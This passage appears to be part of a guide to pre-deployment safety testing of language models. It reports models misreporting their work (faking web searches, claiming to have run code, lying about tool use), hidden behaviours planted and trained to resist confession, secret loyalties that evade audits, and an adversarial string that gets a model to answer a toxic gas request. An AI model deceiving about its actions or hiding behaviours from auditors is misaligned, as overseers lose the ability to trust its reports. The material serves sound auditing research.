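A new developer has no user traffic to draw prompts from, but can use public conversations. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, took about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, and had five OpenAI models write new final answers. They used the failure rates in these answers to predict those in OpenAI's private traffic. The predictions were wrong by a factor of about three on average, and 95% were within a factor of 11. For failures related to agentic tasks, such as lying about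 tool use, the errors were about 37 times larger than for other failures. The bound of 75 a day could therefore be several times too low for the real service, even for ordinary chat.

Recent traffic from an earlier model gives better forecasts, if the test reproduces the conditions of the live service. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) replayed conversations from earlier models with new OpenAI models. Most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the rates after release. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser as a calculator but acts as if it had searched the web. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, and the real rate was 35.2. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the test setup and the live service, and without those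 differences the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. Testers should therefore copy the live system message, tools and sampling settings as closely as they can.

A developer with an earlier model in use should also compare the forecast with that model's failure rates. The replay method was more accurate in only 11 of 20 categories than assuming that rates would stay the same, though it did better where rates had changed substantially.

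Models are also less likely to recognise real conversations as tests. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify transcripts, it labelled at least 98.9% of those from each group of conventional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of those from real traffic. The figure for replayed conversations was much closer to that for real traffic.

### Estimate the risk from failures of an unseen kind

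The baseline can also show how much of the risk comes from problems that nobody has thought of. Suppose the judge flags other harmful answers, and human readers sort them into 12 kinds, five of which occurred once. Dividing the number of kinds seen once by the number of rollouts estimates the chance that the next answer will contain a new kind of failure. Here the estimate is 5/50,000, or 100 such answers a day.

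This is the Good–Turing estimator, which biologists use for undiscovered species. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026) apply it to software releases in *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect*. The estimate is too high on average, which suits a cautious developer, but it is not a 95% upper bound. In a simulation with 20 equally common defects and 25 reports, it reached or exceeded the true value only 53% of the time.

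Testers who check the results repeatedly and stop when the numbers look good also need a different kind of bound, because each check is another chance to stop too early. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) presents a bound that holds at every check simultaneously and tests it on recorded sessions of coding agents. Certifying that the chance of a new kind of failure was below 10% took 3,045 sessions on average, each with a reliable label. With a cheaper, imperfect judge and random checks of its verdicts, the method needed only 896 reliable labels but 8,943 sessions. The bound treats all failures alike, so a very rare but catastrophic kind can remain undiscovered when testing stops.

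### Search for failures, then estimate their frequency

The developer next spends 15,000 rollouts on guided search, in 15 runs of 1,000. The first runs try published attack prompts, which cost little. Later ones use gradients or a judge's scores, each from a different starting point so that they don't all settle on the same failure. People read the answers that the judge flags. The search finds two problems:

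- When users ask in Portuguese about removing mould, the model sometimes recommends a dangerous mixture.
- When a certain meaningless string follows an open request for a toxic gas recipe, the model complies about half the time.

To estimate how often the mould problem will affect users, the developer samples 2,000 rollouts on new Portuguese questions about mould and finds 40 failures, a rate of 2%. A classifier finds 200 such questions among a million public conversations. Multiplying the two rates gives 4 failures per million queries, or 4 a day.

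Other cleaning questions may cause the same failure, so the developer uses the remaining 8,000 rollouts for importance sampling. The developer uses two copies of the model, fine-tuned on different examples of dangerous cleaning advice, as proposals, and samples cleaning questions more often than they occur in real traffic. After reweighting, the two proposals give estimates of 6 and 9 failures a day. The developer uses the higher estimate, which is usually the better one. Both estimates are consistent with the baseline test finding no failures, because 50,000 rollouts would show none about two times in three even if the true rate were 9 a day.

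An estimate of 9 a day is just inside the limit, but if the public prompts differ enough from real use to make that estimate three times too low, the true rate is 27 a day. The developer should therefore train the model to avoid the mistake and repeat the measurement on prompts not used in the training.

The meaningless string adds almost nothing to the daily rate, but an attacker who knows it gets a harmful answer in about two attempts.

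### Test how far each failure spreads

The developer uses the last 5,000 rollouts on the new model to test whether small changes to a failing prompt remove the failure. It takes ten mould questions that each fail about 20% of the time, rewords each in 25 ways and samples every version ten times. If rewording made no difference, about 223 of the 250 versions would fail at least once. 150 do, so the failure persists across many rewordings, and blocking the original questions would not fix it.

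The developer also makes 100 variants of the meaningless string, each with one token changed, and samples 25 answers to each. Only three variants still work, so this failure is narrow. A filter that blocks the exact string would stop people from reusing it, but another search might find a different string that works.

A developer with access to the weights can also measure the smallest change to the activations that makes the model give dangerous advice, and use the size of that change to calculate whether a random noise test would have found the failure.

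### Choose a method by question and access

The developer in this example has full access, but outside evaluators often see only a model's answers. Each cell in the table gives the method to try first, followed by the error to expect.

| Question | Outputs only | Output probabilities | Full weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does a failure exist? | Known attack prompts, then a search guided by a judge. Misses failures that give no partial score. | A search for prompts that make a chosen bad answer more likely. Misses failures worded differently. | Gradient-guided search. Misses failures if gradients are masked, and may find activations that no prompt produces. |
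| How often does it happen? | Plain sampling of realistic prompts. Cannot rule out rates much below 3/n. | Importance sampling with another model as the proposal. Far too low if the proposal misses a kind of failure. | Importance sampling with an altered copy of the model. Far too low for the same reason. |
| What causes it? | Changing one feature of the prompt at a time. Confuses features that tend to occur together. | The same changes, scored by the probability of the bad answer. May explain only that answer. | Ablation and patching, with random controls. Backup components hide causes, and bad replacement values create false ones. |

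To score an answer written by another model, the tester needs the probability of every token in it. A service that gives probabilities for only the few most likely tokens at each step may not be enough for importance sampling.

### Use planted failures to measure the test

If a guided search finds nothing, the model may be safe or the search may be weak. Testers can measure how strong a search is by running it on models with planted failures and counting how many it finds. They should include unaltered models too, and the people running the search should not know which are which.

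In the example, the developer spends 1,000 rollouts on each of 20 models, ten of which have a planted failure. The search finds six of the ten and raises one false alarm. With so few models, the 95% confidence interval for the search's success rate runs from 26% to 88%. The real search had 15 runs, but that doesn't make it 15 times as reliable as a single run, because the runs may all be unable to detect the same failure.

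Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) publicly released 56 such models in *AuditBench*. Each is a version of Llama 3.3 70B with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as inventing citations or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Sheshadri and colleagues also trained the models not to confess. An auditing agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each tool and then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. The audit succeeded if any guess was right.

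| Tools given to the agent | Audits that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat, and raw text for the model to continue, written by a helper model | 58.0% |
| Chat, and forced openings for the model's answers, written by a helper model | 51.6% |
| Chat, and transcripts from Petri | 30.9% |
| Chat, and a steering vector for honesty | 22.3% |

Some tools made the agent worse at auditing by sending it after false leads. For example, models steered towards honesty often admitted to faults they did not have. Other tools went unused. The agent never tried a basic version of text continuation in two thirds of the audits that offered it. Testers should measure the whole procedure, including the people or agents who run it, because a tool that works well alone may add nothing to an audit.

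At these success rates, a clean audit is weak evidence that a model has no hidden behaviour. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 50% chance that a model has one, and that the audit never raises false alarms. A clean result from an audit with a 58% success rate would lower that probability to 30%. On the models that were hardest to audit, the average success rate across tools was 22.2%, so a clean result would lower it only to 44%. A real audit would be weaker still, because someone would have to work out which of the ten guesses was right.

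Sheshadri and colleagues report that three of four human teams identified a model's hidden objective in a 2025 auditing game by Marks and colleagues. In the auditing game on underperformance, however, access to the model's outputs alone was not enough.

Prompt-based audits do worst on failures that need an unusual trigger. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, trained models to encourage extreme acts in support of one politician, but only for users whose extreme views would benefit that politician. The models did this in about 70% of conversations that met this condition. Five fixed methods of questioning, each using 30 answers per model, never exposed the behaviour unless the auditor knew which politician to ask about. Even then, the best method succeeded only 17% of the time.

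The same experiments show why testers need unaltered models for comparison. When Petri's instructions included both the politician and the trigger, the smallest trained model showed the loyal behaviour in 40% of audits. An unaltered model of the same size gave loyal-looking answers in 70%.

A tester who has access to a model's weights and suspects a particular behaviour can try to train the model to show it. Kane, Jiao and colleagues found in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) that models learn a behaviour more easily if they already have it in a hidden form. They let training change only a small random share of the adjustable weights, because a model can learn almost anything if all of them can change. In five pairs of models, ten prompt-based attacks failed to distinguish the model with a planted behaviour from its control, but training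 5% of the weights distinguished them in every pair.

Kane and colleagues also tried the method on a natural failure. The model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sometimes claims to have run code when it hasn't. With 5% of the adjustable weights, it learned to do this 64% as strongly as with all of them. The figure was 0% for lashing out at users and for recommending hard drugs, two behaviors that a large prompt search had never found in this model. The researchers have not compared the method with others in a realistic audit.

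### Whether planted failures resemble natural ones

A search that finds most planted failures may do worse on natural ones if the planting leaves traces. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) examines 33 models trained on narrow topics such as false facts about baking. Even on unrelated text, the differences between each model's activations and those of the original model point to the training topic. An agent that could see these differences was more than twice as good at identifying the general aim of the training as agents that could only chat with the models, and over 30 times better at identifying details. Mixing ordinary text into the training data removed most of the traces.

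Models that behave alike can also differ greatly in how easy they are to audit. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, built 61 small models using seven training methods and adjusted the training so that each behaviour appeared about equally often whichever method they used. Tools that read activations still worked much better on some models than others. The behaviour was often harder to detect when the researchers had put it in the model's original training data, which is closer to how natural failures arise. It was generally much harder to detect in models that had learned it by imitating another model's answers.

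Planting can also make detection harder if it damages the model. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, studied 80 published models with hidden decision rules. Their chat quality was 86% of the original model's, and their written reasoning was easy to tell apart from the original's. When the researchers retrained the models with a gentler method, a tool that translates activations into words was better at revealing the hidden rules of models that recovered more of their general abilities.

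A success rate on planted failures depends on how the developer planted them, and could be higher or lower than the rate on natural failures. Developers should plant failures with several training methods, check that the altered models still chat normally, and report the lowest success rate as well as the average. They can also try their tests on natural failures found in earlier models. Williams and colleagues did this with calculator hacking and found that their audit would have caught it before release, though this is only one failure, and a fairly common one.

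### What to report

A reader can judge a safety test if the report gives the following:

- **Distribution:** where the prompts came from, how the testers selected them, and the system message, tools and sampling settings.
- **Trials:** the number of prompts, the rollouts per prompt and how many trials were independent.
- **Perturbation size:** for noise or steering, the length of the change, the layer, the number of dimensions and the typical length of the activation.
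- **Search effort:** the methods, level of access, number of runs and total queries, including runs that found nothing.
- **Judge error:** the share of real failures the judge missed and the share of safe answers it flagged. Lamerton and Roger, for example, compared their judge with human labels on 50 conversations. The two agreed on 45, and the other five were false alarms.
- **Bounds:** the upper bound on the failure rate, adjusted for judge error, and separately the estimated rate of each known failure.
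- **Planted failures:** how many the test found and missed, how the developer made them, and the number of false alarms on unaltered models.

Official guidance covers only part of this list. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments until March 2026 on draft guidance from NIST, the US standards agency. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) describes the practices as voluntary and notes that they include analysing and reporting results. NIST's *New Report*, which introduces a separate publication on statistical models, warns that common ways of reporting benchmark results can hide assumptions and misstate uncertainty. Both NIST documents concern benchmarks, which correspond to the random baseline in this plan. The best-practice document from NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, excludes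 red-teaming, most issues specific to agents, and the interpretation of results.

Developers publish their test results in system cards, the documents that accompany new models. OpenAI's system cards include scores on real prompts that made earlier models misbehave. These scores can help compare models, but they don't measure how often users will see a failure. Williams and colleagues propose that developers also publish predicted failure rates in system cards and check the predictions after release. OpenAI has started using their replay method before releases, alongside targeted tests and red-teaming.
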